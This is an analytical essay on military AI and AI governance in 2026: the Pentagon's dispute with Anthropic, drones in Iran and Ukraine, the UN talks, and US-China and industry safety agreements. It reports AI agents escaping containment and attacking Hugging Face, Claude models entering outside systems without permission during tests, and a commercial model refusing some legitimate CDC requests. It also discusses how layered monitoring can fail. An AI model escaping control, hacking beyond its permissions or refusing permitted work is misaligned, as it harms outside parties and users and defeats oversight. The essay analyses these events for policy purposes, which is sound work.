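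In the memorandum, Hegseth tells the military that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment. AI researchers use the word for how well a system's behavior matches what people intend, so an imperfectly aligned model might pursue the wrong aim or exceed its orders. In an office memorandum, alignment can also mean agreement between departments, and Hegseth uses the verb in roughly that sense elsewhere. The technical meaning seems more likely because he is comparing risks, but under either meaning he is telling the military to choose speed when in doubt.

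No single ranking can be right for every use of AI. Suppose another round of tests takes $d$ days, each day of delay does harm $L$, and the tests lower the chance of a failure that would do harm $H$ by $q$. Waiting is worthwhile if

$$qH > Ld$$

The memorandum applies the same ranking to a model that drafts routine letters and a model that helps choose targets. The military should probably deploy the letter-drafting model quickly because it can do little harm. The targeting model could kill the wrong people, so even a small reduction in the chance of failure may justify a few weeks' delay.

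### Half as many independent testers

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to judge weapons they wanted to buy. The office oversees realistic tests of major systems and reports to both the defense secretary and Congress.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink from about 94 people to 46: 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. He also ended its contractor support. He said that the office duplicated other work and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

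Some duplication is useful when the other testers work for the people rushing to deploy. In the historical pairs, the careful side had someone with the authority to insist on tests, and this office had been the closest the Pentagon came to that. But the cuts did not end the testing of AI models. The August ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), describes how the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new version of Anthropic's Claude before the military uses it. Under the January memorandum, they have 30 days from a model's public release to finish, unless the developer gives them access earlier.

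### The Pentagon against Anthropic

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without a human decision. That fall, the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

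Anthropic's chief executive gave different reasons for the two limits in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He thought that fully autonomous weapons might one day be essential to defense, but that current models were too unreliable to run them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable, but it had not accepted. He saw surveillance as a problem of law as well as reliability. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

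The Pentagon mainly argued that elected leaders and their appointees, not a supplier, should decide how the military uses a lawful tool. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said that Anthropic had expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that such restrictions leave commanders uncertain about a tool they depend on. Anthropic replied that it had never wanted a role in operational decisions.

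The Pentagon had some reason to worry that a model might refuse a request at a bad moment. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its legitimate requests. But the military used a different version, with no safeguard that could interrupt its work. The two disputed limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude, and it could not change or shut down a model after delivering it.

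That arrangement also has a disadvantage for safety, because a developer that can't see how its model fails in the field depends on the military to report the failures.

On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to declare the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress created mainly to keep out foreign saboteurs. He also threatened to compel it to supply Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, which would have treated the company as essential. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and told defense contractors to stop doing business with it. The military had up to six months to replace Claude, so it could still use the model when the war with Iran began on February 28.

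Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. The results so far conflict:

- On April 8, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend one designation while it considered the case. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against interfering with the military's choice of AI "during an active military conflict".
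- On August 27, a judge in California ruled that the other designation was unlawful and that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it.
- On September 25, the appeals court upheld the designation before it by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge thought that openly enforcing a restriction was not the kind of risk the law covers.

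On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive branch.

The dispute shows how a military customer can weaken a developer's limits by turning to other suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers that had never raised the same concerns, and OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break. OpenAI said its deal included safeguards, but Amodei called them "safety theater" in a message to his staff. If a less careful company takes over the work, the first company's refusal does little to reduce the danger, much as holding back does little in Tan's model. Employees of OpenAI and Google nevertheless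 filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

A developer with a much better model has more bargaining power. The government was reluctant to give up a capable supplier even after calling it a threat to national security. On March 4, a day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos.

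The disputed restrictions limited how the military could use Claude, not how Anthropic trained or tested it. Removing them would have made a dangerous use more likely without making the model itself less safe. The dispute is evidence of pressure on a developer's safety judgments, but Anthropic did not yield.

### AI in the wars in Iran and Ukraine

In March, the American military confirmed that it was using AI in the war with Iran and said that people make the final decisions (Fox News, *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). Such tools can sort through surveillance data and suggest targets much faster than analysts can.

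Human review is a weaker safeguard when there are many more decisions to make. Suppose analysts consider 50 targets a day, two of which are mistakes, and catch three-quarters of the mistakes. About one wrong target gets through every two days. If AI raises the number of targets to 500 with the same error rate, the analysts would have to catch 97.5% of the mistakes to keep the number of wrong targets that get through the same, with a tenth of the time for each target. AI could also reduce the error rate, but commanders need to measure any reduction before they rely on it.

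On the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed well over 100 people. Of the war's errors, this one raised the most serious questions about AI, and members of Congress asked whether AI had helped select the target. According to press accounts, a preliminary military inquiry in March attributed the strike to outdated intelligence about the site, a kind of mistake that long predates AI. AI could still have played a role, since software that works from an outdated record can pass the error on faster, and a person who checks the target against the same record may not notice.

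In Ukraine, the pressure for autonomy comes mostly from jamming. Both sides block the radio signals that pilots use to steer small attack drones. Once a pilot has selected a target, some drones can now follow it on their own for the last few hundred meters. In 2025, Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a Washington research organization, reported that this ability could raise the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. An army that refused to use such software would need several times as many drones to do the same damage.

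This is the clearest case of a war pushing an army to give machines more control. The software is simple, however, and building a drone that can recognize a tank does little to advance AI that can do AI research. A person also usually still chooses the target. Activists told the Associated Press that armed drones able to attack independently have appeared in some conflicts but are not yet widespread, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

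### A new command for drones

On September 30, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes as a way to combine the military's drone operations. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a one-page memorandum of November 30 sets the schedule. Officials were to discuss new legal powers with Congress by the end of December and send Trump a nominee for commander by January 7, 2027. The command should begin operating by October 1, 2027.

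Congress must pass a law to create a new command of this kind. But according to the memorandum, if it doesn't, the defense secretary can delegate the powers he already has.

The command is mostly about buying and using large numbers of cheap drones, so it has little direct effect on advanced AI. It could matter more over time if Higgs is right about emergency powers, because an organization with its own budget, careers and suppliers will keep arguing for autonomous weapons after the war that made them seem urgent ends.

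### The decision in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. On November 21, 2026, they agreed to spend two years drafting an international instrument, but did not decide whether it would be binding. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiating a binding treaty within one year. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries supported a legally binding ban.

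The talks take place under a weapons convention with 128 members, any of which can block a decision. Russia objected to the binding version, and activists also blamed the United States. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's reporting, notes that the members have not passed a new weapons law in 30 years.

The wars under way probably contributed to the weak result by making the military powers less willing to accept limits, but the same talks had achieved little in calmer years under the same voting rule. The talks also lacked one of the conditions that successful agreements have had, because compliance would be very hard to check, even in peacetime. A drone that needs a person's approval to fire can look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other.

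### What is known about China

China has published nothing as detailed as Hegseth's memorandum, so outsiders rely on official papers, purchasing notices and military journals. Its 2019 defense white paper describes warfare as becoming "intelligentized", meaning that AI shapes how armies gather information, make decisions and fight. Purchasing notices and press reports show that the Chinese military has sought systems built on models from DeepSeek, a private Chinese developer. Like the Pentagon, the Chinese military is adopting commercial AI as well as building its own.

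Some Chinese officers and defense researchers worry about adopting military AI too quickly. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed Chinese-language journal articles and found concerns about poor data, inadequate testing and systems that commanders could not trust. The articles do not show that the writers' superiors have slowed adoption.

China's diplomatic position leaves its armed forces a lot of freedom. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, it proposed banning autonomous weapons that combine five features: they are lethal, operate without any human involvement, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. The ban would not cover a weapon with a working off switch. China went further on nuclear weapons in November 2024, when Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should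 control the decision to use them. But neither China nor the United States signed a broader declaration on military AI at a conference in Spain in February 2026.

It's hard to say whether the American or Chinese military is more careful. The American record looks worse partly because more of it is public. Anthropic could sue the government and obtain its internal documents, which a Chinese company would find very difficult. Secrecy also gives each side a reason to assume the other is moving quickly. Hegseth publicly ranked speed above alignment, so Chinese officers who want fewer tests can now quote him.

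### How much of this was due to war

Most of the American changes came before the war with Iran, so the war can't have caused them. Hegseth cut the testing office nine months before the war, the argument with Anthropic started in the fall of 2025, and GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* dates the launch of GenAI.mil to the month before the January memorandum.

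Rivalry with other powers is a better explanation, since the memorandum is about staying ahead of adversaries. But the Trump administration also dislikes regulation in general and had removed civilian rules on AI in its first week, so it might have cut the testing office even without a rival.

The appeals court's decision in April is stronger evidence that war itself matters. The judges cited an active conflict as a reason not to interfere, so the war weakened one of the few outside checks on the Pentagon. We don't know whether they would have decided differently in peacetime, and by September the same court had upheld the designation on its merits.

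However, in June, while the conflict with Iran was unresolved, Trump signed an executive order on AI security and a national security memorandum. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, interprets them as a turn toward caution about the most advanced models, though both also call for faster adoption. The government was therefore hurrying to use AI while becoming more worried about what AI could do. This suggests that its urgency about drones and office software doesn't tell us much about how it would treat a system that could escape control.

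Officials would also deny that speed and safety are opposites. Michael told reporters that speed "defines victory in the AI era". A soldier without a working defense against drones is in danger today, and a careful test that takes a year won't help him. This is a good argument for quickly fielding tools whose failures are small and visible. It's much weaker for systems whose failures could spread before anyone noticed them, and the January memorandum doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of system.

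The Pentagon is also a small customer. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, while the memorandum refers to hundreds of billions of dollars in private AI investment. A contract that size gives companies little reason to redesign their models. Losing access to every defense contractor is a far bigger threat, and Anthropic presented evidence that the designation could lead to canceled contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

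None of this shows that AI companies tested their models less in 2026 because of the military. To find out, researchers could record how long each developer tests a model before release, and compare developers that have military contracts with those that don't. Suppose that testing time fell from 60 days to 40 among the military's suppliers, and from 60 to 50 among the others. The estimated effect of military work would be

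$$(40 - 60) - (50 - 60) = -10 \text{ days}$$

and commercial pressure or better tools would explain the other ten. The trouble is finding a comparison group, because Google, OpenAI and xAI got Pentagon agreements of the same size as Anthropic's at about the same time. Comparing versions within one company could work better: if staff shortened or skipped tests for a military version that they completed for the commercial one, commercial competition alone would not explain it. An internal message canceling a test in order to meet the Pentagon's 30-day deadline would be more direct evidence still.

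## The AI alarm of 2026 and the agreements that followed

The most alarming AI incident of 2026 happened at a commercial laboratory, not in a war. That summer, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from the environment meant to contain them and attacked Hugging Face, which runs a popular site for sharing AI models. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, so this was close to the warning shot some people had hoped would come before anything worse.

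The political alarm came later, in September, and had other causes besides the attack. Martin describes two in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Anthropic had just reported that users in several countries had tried to use its Claude models for research that could help build biological weapons. Scientists' warnings had also been mounting, while more people saw for themselves how powerful AI had become.

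### Warnings from inside the laboratories

On September 8, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He accused both companies of racing to build AI that improves itself.

According to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake. Researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. Coxon didn't think private companies should be making that choice alone.

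Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, or about 1% a year if the risk is spread evenly. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His estimate is a personal judgment that nobody can check, but he had little to gain by exaggerating while working for a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public.

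That weekend, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was doing more of the work of building its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly aligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

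Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or pursue plans of their own, and researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He now considers existing models an almost endless source of insight. If he is right, this weakens the argument that safety researchers always need the next model, and a delay would do more good now than in 2023.

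He hopes to gain an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability. If those levels are $T$ years away at the present pace, gaining $d$ years means cutting the pace to

$$\frac{T}{T + d}$$

of what it was. With one year left, an extra year would require half the present speed, and two extra years would require a third. That is a large cut, although Amodei says progress would still seem fast. With four years left, an extra year would require only a 20% cut, so a slowdown is much less painful if it starts early.

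His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company lets a team of outside evaluators work inside it, with access like an employee's. They would check its training methods and promises as well as its finished models. Banks sometimes have supervisors of this kind.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advances without checks. Some of this would be legally difficult, since competition law can forbid rivals to agree to hold back products, so he wants governments to help.
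3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which doesn't require it to slow down.

### Rivals agree within a day

Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI supported Amodei within 24 hours, according to Martin. This was surprising from such fierce competitors, but none of them gave anything up by agreeing. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, most students also pledged more than they later paid.

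Martin says the companies see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. But assurance alone would not solve a true prisoner's dilemma. Let $R$ be a company's payoff if both slow down, and $T$ its payoff if it races while the other slows down. In a prisoner's dilemma $T > R$, so a company does better by racing even when it can see that its rival has slowed down. To change that, the penalty for racing would have to exceed $T - R$. If instead $R > T$, as in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, each company would prefer to slow down once it could see that the other had, and embedded evaluators might provide enough assurance.

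Coxon's account of his colleagues fits the trust dilemma, because they believed in the danger but continued because they feared a competitor. The financial incentives look more like a prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and if one slowed down, the other could win over its investors by continuing to race. AI stocks fell after the calls for restraint. Martin adds that investment in AI could reach 2.5% of American economic output in 2027, so a slowdown could hurt many people outside the industry.

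### The Washington summit

The first government agreement came out of talks about trade. In late September, American and Chinese negotiators discussed AI during economic consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xi Jinping arrived in Washington on September 23 for a three-day state visit. That day, the two governments added two months to a trade truce that was due to expire in November (WPLG's *Trump hails ‘truly great friendship’ with China’s Xi Jinping as summit begins* (2026) calls the truce fragile).

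When the visit ended, the White House announced that the two countries would set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirms this and adds that they agreed to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November. They also promised to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

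Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans beforehand for an incident line. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) describes the visit as more ceremony than substance and lists coal sales and two pandas for an American zoo among its other results.

An incident channel could still be valuable. In RAND's exercise, players who blamed China for a cyberattack prepared for war, while those who blamed a rogue AI wanted to work with China. Suppose that American AI agents damage a Chinese power grid, and that Chinese officials think an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. Washington then sends a message that it was an accident. If it would send that message 90% of the time after a real accident, and with probability $q$ after a deliberate attack, the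 Chinese should put the chance of an accident at

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + q}$$

If an attacker would lie 90% of the time, the message gives them no information and the chance stays at 50%, but if an attacker would lie only 10% of the time, the chance rises to 90%. So the channel works only if sending a false message is difficult or harms the sender. Hard-to-forge technical records and a history of honest reports about smaller incidents would help. This is a good reason for the two governments to start using the channel before they need it.

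Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the U.S. and Chinese governments to be able to alert each other quickly when something went seriously wrong with one of their models. By November, they still had not explained how the channel would work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements left out who would staff it and what would happen after an alert. Without a threshold for alerts, officials could decide that an embarrassing incident wasn't serious enough to report.

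### The White House Accord

On September 29, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of controls that companies training and deploying the most advanced models should have:

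1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use. These cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems get fixed.

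The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The promise about hacking was clearly a response to the Hugging Face attack and other recent incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into outside systems without permission during tests, and Meta had disclosed an incident of its own.

The accord has no legal force and creates no new regulatory requirements, so a company that ignored its auditor would face embarrassment but no fine for breaking the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

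The four layers also give less protection than four independent inspections would. If each inspection missed 30% of serious problems, only $0.3^4$, or about 0.8%, would get past all four. But the second layer checks the first, and the board committee depends on what the others report, so a danger that the monitoring never records could get past every layer.

One reported case suggests that such a system can fail when executives don't act on warnings from inside the company. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that *The New York Times* revealed on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that gets such warnings directly might help, but OpenAI's history is a reason for doubt. Its board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief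 executive, in November 2023 and reinstated him within a week, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

The report about OpenAI also suggests that developers can cut corners on safety without a war, though a war might make this worse. If the report is right, managers at a leading developer overrode safety concerns for commercial reasons or out of overconfidence, while facing no military threat.

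The accord does not address the speed of AI progress, although Amodei had asked for a slowdown two weeks earlier. The signatories promised more checks instead. If Gan's model is right, those checks would only partly reduce the risk.

### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on November 19 in Shenzhen, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day, Bessent described an understanding between them that military AI decisions should involve humans. He considered it one of the trip's major achievements, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne.

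Bessent described the understanding in three ways in one interview. He first said humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, and finally that no major operation should be launched without a human. The first version would cover a drone that chooses its own target in the last few hundred meters of its flight. The other two probably would not, because a single drone strike is not a major operation. "Involved" is also vague, since an officer who approves a list of 500 targets in an hour is involved in each one. The understanding covers more kinds of weapons than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden on nuclear weapons, but it is less precise.

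BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders also agreed to set up minimum guardrails for AI safety, but it doesn't describe any. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence and were both very interested in it, but he gave no specific definition.

That omission matters because officials and researchers may mean different things by "superintelligence." On September 29, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use, and the White House said that Xi had agreed to use the new term as well (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)). Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that greatly exceeds people, which would be the most important kind to limit. If officials use the same word for a program that sorts mail, a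 promise about it could refer to almost any AI system.

At the same summit, Trump rejected international rules on AI. He acknowledged that AI's risks needed careful management but said the United States would resist measures that stifled the technology, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Xi called for the United States and China to address security risks together and keep AI under human control (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). A deal between the two governments could satisfy both men, because Trump objected to global regulation and Xi was asking for bilateral coordination. Such a deal would leave out every other country.

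### Tighter chip controls

On November 16, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new limits also cover data centers in other countries where Chinese customers rent computing power. The most advanced chip China could buy with a license was still the H200, Nvidia's second-best AI chip.

It's hard to know what message the new limits sent, because they followed spying allegations connected to Nvidia, which gave the department a reason to act unrelated to the AI talks. Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the military understanding, but also that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

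In the simplest race models, a bigger lead makes the leader safer, so chip controls could reduce the risk if American companies used the extra time for testing. But the controls could also make China less willing to accept limits that preserve an American advantage. The Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan for that reason. Amodei wants both coordination with China and strict export controls. The leaders reached an understanding in Shenzhen days after new controls, which is weak evidence that the two can coexist. However, that understanding required almost nothing of either side, so we don't know whether a more demanding one would have survived.

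### What had changed by December

On November 10, Bessent said that the planned dialogue with China would cover how to assess advanced models before companies deploy them and how to keep people in charge of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The talks had not taken place a week later, and it is unclear whether they did before the end of the month. The two presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, but that does not replace a meeting of specialists who could agree on what counts as an incident.

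Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in late November, set out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps toward following them voluntarily and hoped to formalize those steps over time. He still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

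OpenAI's conduct was mixed. Altman said the company would delay going public until it could make confident decisions about safety. The delay may reduce the pressure to please investors every quarter, but it does not in itself slow the release of any model. On the day of the accord, OpenAI presented products meant to make AI more capable and independent. It was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, which could pay for more computing power.

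By December there were new checks and new promises, but no clear evidence that progress had slowed. It was also too early to expect much, because the models released that fall were probably already in training or testing when Amodei wrote his first essay. If any company had cut its pace by half, the effect should show up during 2027 as longer gaps between models or smaller improvements. Even then, outsiders could mistake a technical difficulty for restraint. Evaluators inside the company could clear this up if they were free to publish what they saw.

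### Progress, self-policing or cover

Supporters of the accord disagreed about how much it had achieved. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said that companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start". Amodei's view is reasonable. Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, but three weeks after Coxon resigned, he got the heads of rival companies to accept outside audits. An alarming audit finding could also give Congress, which is considering stricter bills, a reason to act.

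The political communication scholar Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, which is why he doesn't want the competitors to regulate themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it down. Coxon made a similar objection, although he was more worried about the technology than many critics of the industry are.

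In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes about AI, criticizes Anthropic's wider strategy. Amodei calls this strategy a race to the top, because he expects a successful company with good safety practices to push others to copy them. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic also pushes others to build superintelligence sooner, and that even its best practices are badly inadequate. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but thinks the influence is worth it. Mowshowitz notes that a company could still set an example from second place.

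A more suspicious view is that talk of safety protects the leading companies. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping rules to suit itself. He also says that pacing would not take away companies' commercial advantage. That depends on the kind of limit. Limiting how fast every company may improve its models would preserve a six-month lead, whereas capping how capable the models may become would let competitors catch up. A leader that wanted protection would therefore prefer a limit on speed.

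Some of Amodei's other proposals don't fit this suspicion. He wants any federal law to leave states free to pass stricter ones in most areas, and he opposes letting companies escape liability by complying with it. A company trying to protect itself would probably ask for the opposite on both points. It would also be unlikely to invite outsiders to watch its training methods, unless it could control what they reported. A company can be both self-interested and sincerely afraid, and the proposals need to work even if companies' motives are bad.

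### A test held during a truce

Earlier crises led to agreements when both sides saw the danger as shared and could more or less check each other's compliance. The agreements of 2026 mostly fit that pattern, because governments and companies accepted measures that were easy to carry out or easy to observe and left out the burdensome ones.

| Promise | Who made it | Cost of keeping it | How others could check |
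|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic | Moderate | The evaluators, if they can publish |
| Channel for AI incidents | United States and China | Low | Only if an incident becomes known in another way |
| Four layers of controls | Six companies | Moderate | Outside audits, if the results become public |
| Humans involved in military decisions | United States and China | Low, as worded | Hardly at all |
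| Limits on the speed of AI development | Nobody, as a binding promise | High | Inspections and records of computing power |

The military understanding differs from the other agreements because compliance would be so hard to check. But vague promises don't need much checking, so it will count against the pattern only if both armies give up weapons they would otherwise have used.

The episode only moderately supports the counterclaim that alarm leads to talks, because the timing has other explanations. Trump and Xi had planned four meetings in 2026 and needed things to announce at each one. Biden and Xi had made a promise about AI and nuclear weapons in 2024 without any incident like the Hugging Face attack. The alarm probably explains the safety accord that six companies signed in September better than it explains the channel with China.

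It's also too soon to conclude that the alarm failed to produce anything stronger. The hotline took eight months after the Cuban missile crisis and the partial test ban took nine. Nine months from Amodei's first essay would be June 2027. But he expected much more dangerous agents between roughly March and September 2027, so negotiators may have less time than they did in 1963.

The biggest limitation is that relations between the United States and China were unusually good. The United States was fighting Iran, but it had a trade truce with China, and the two countries' leaders met regularly. People who worry about a world in crisis fear that AI agents will escape during a confrontation over Taiwan, with each government suspecting the other. The September talks were part of trade consultations, so a dispute over tariffs or weapons sales could have ended them.

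The truce was due to expire in January 2027, and Reuters expected its fate to depend on a fourth meeting between Trump and Xi, in Miami in mid-December. If relations collapse and officials still answer the other side's warnings, that would be much better evidence that AI agreements can survive a crisis.
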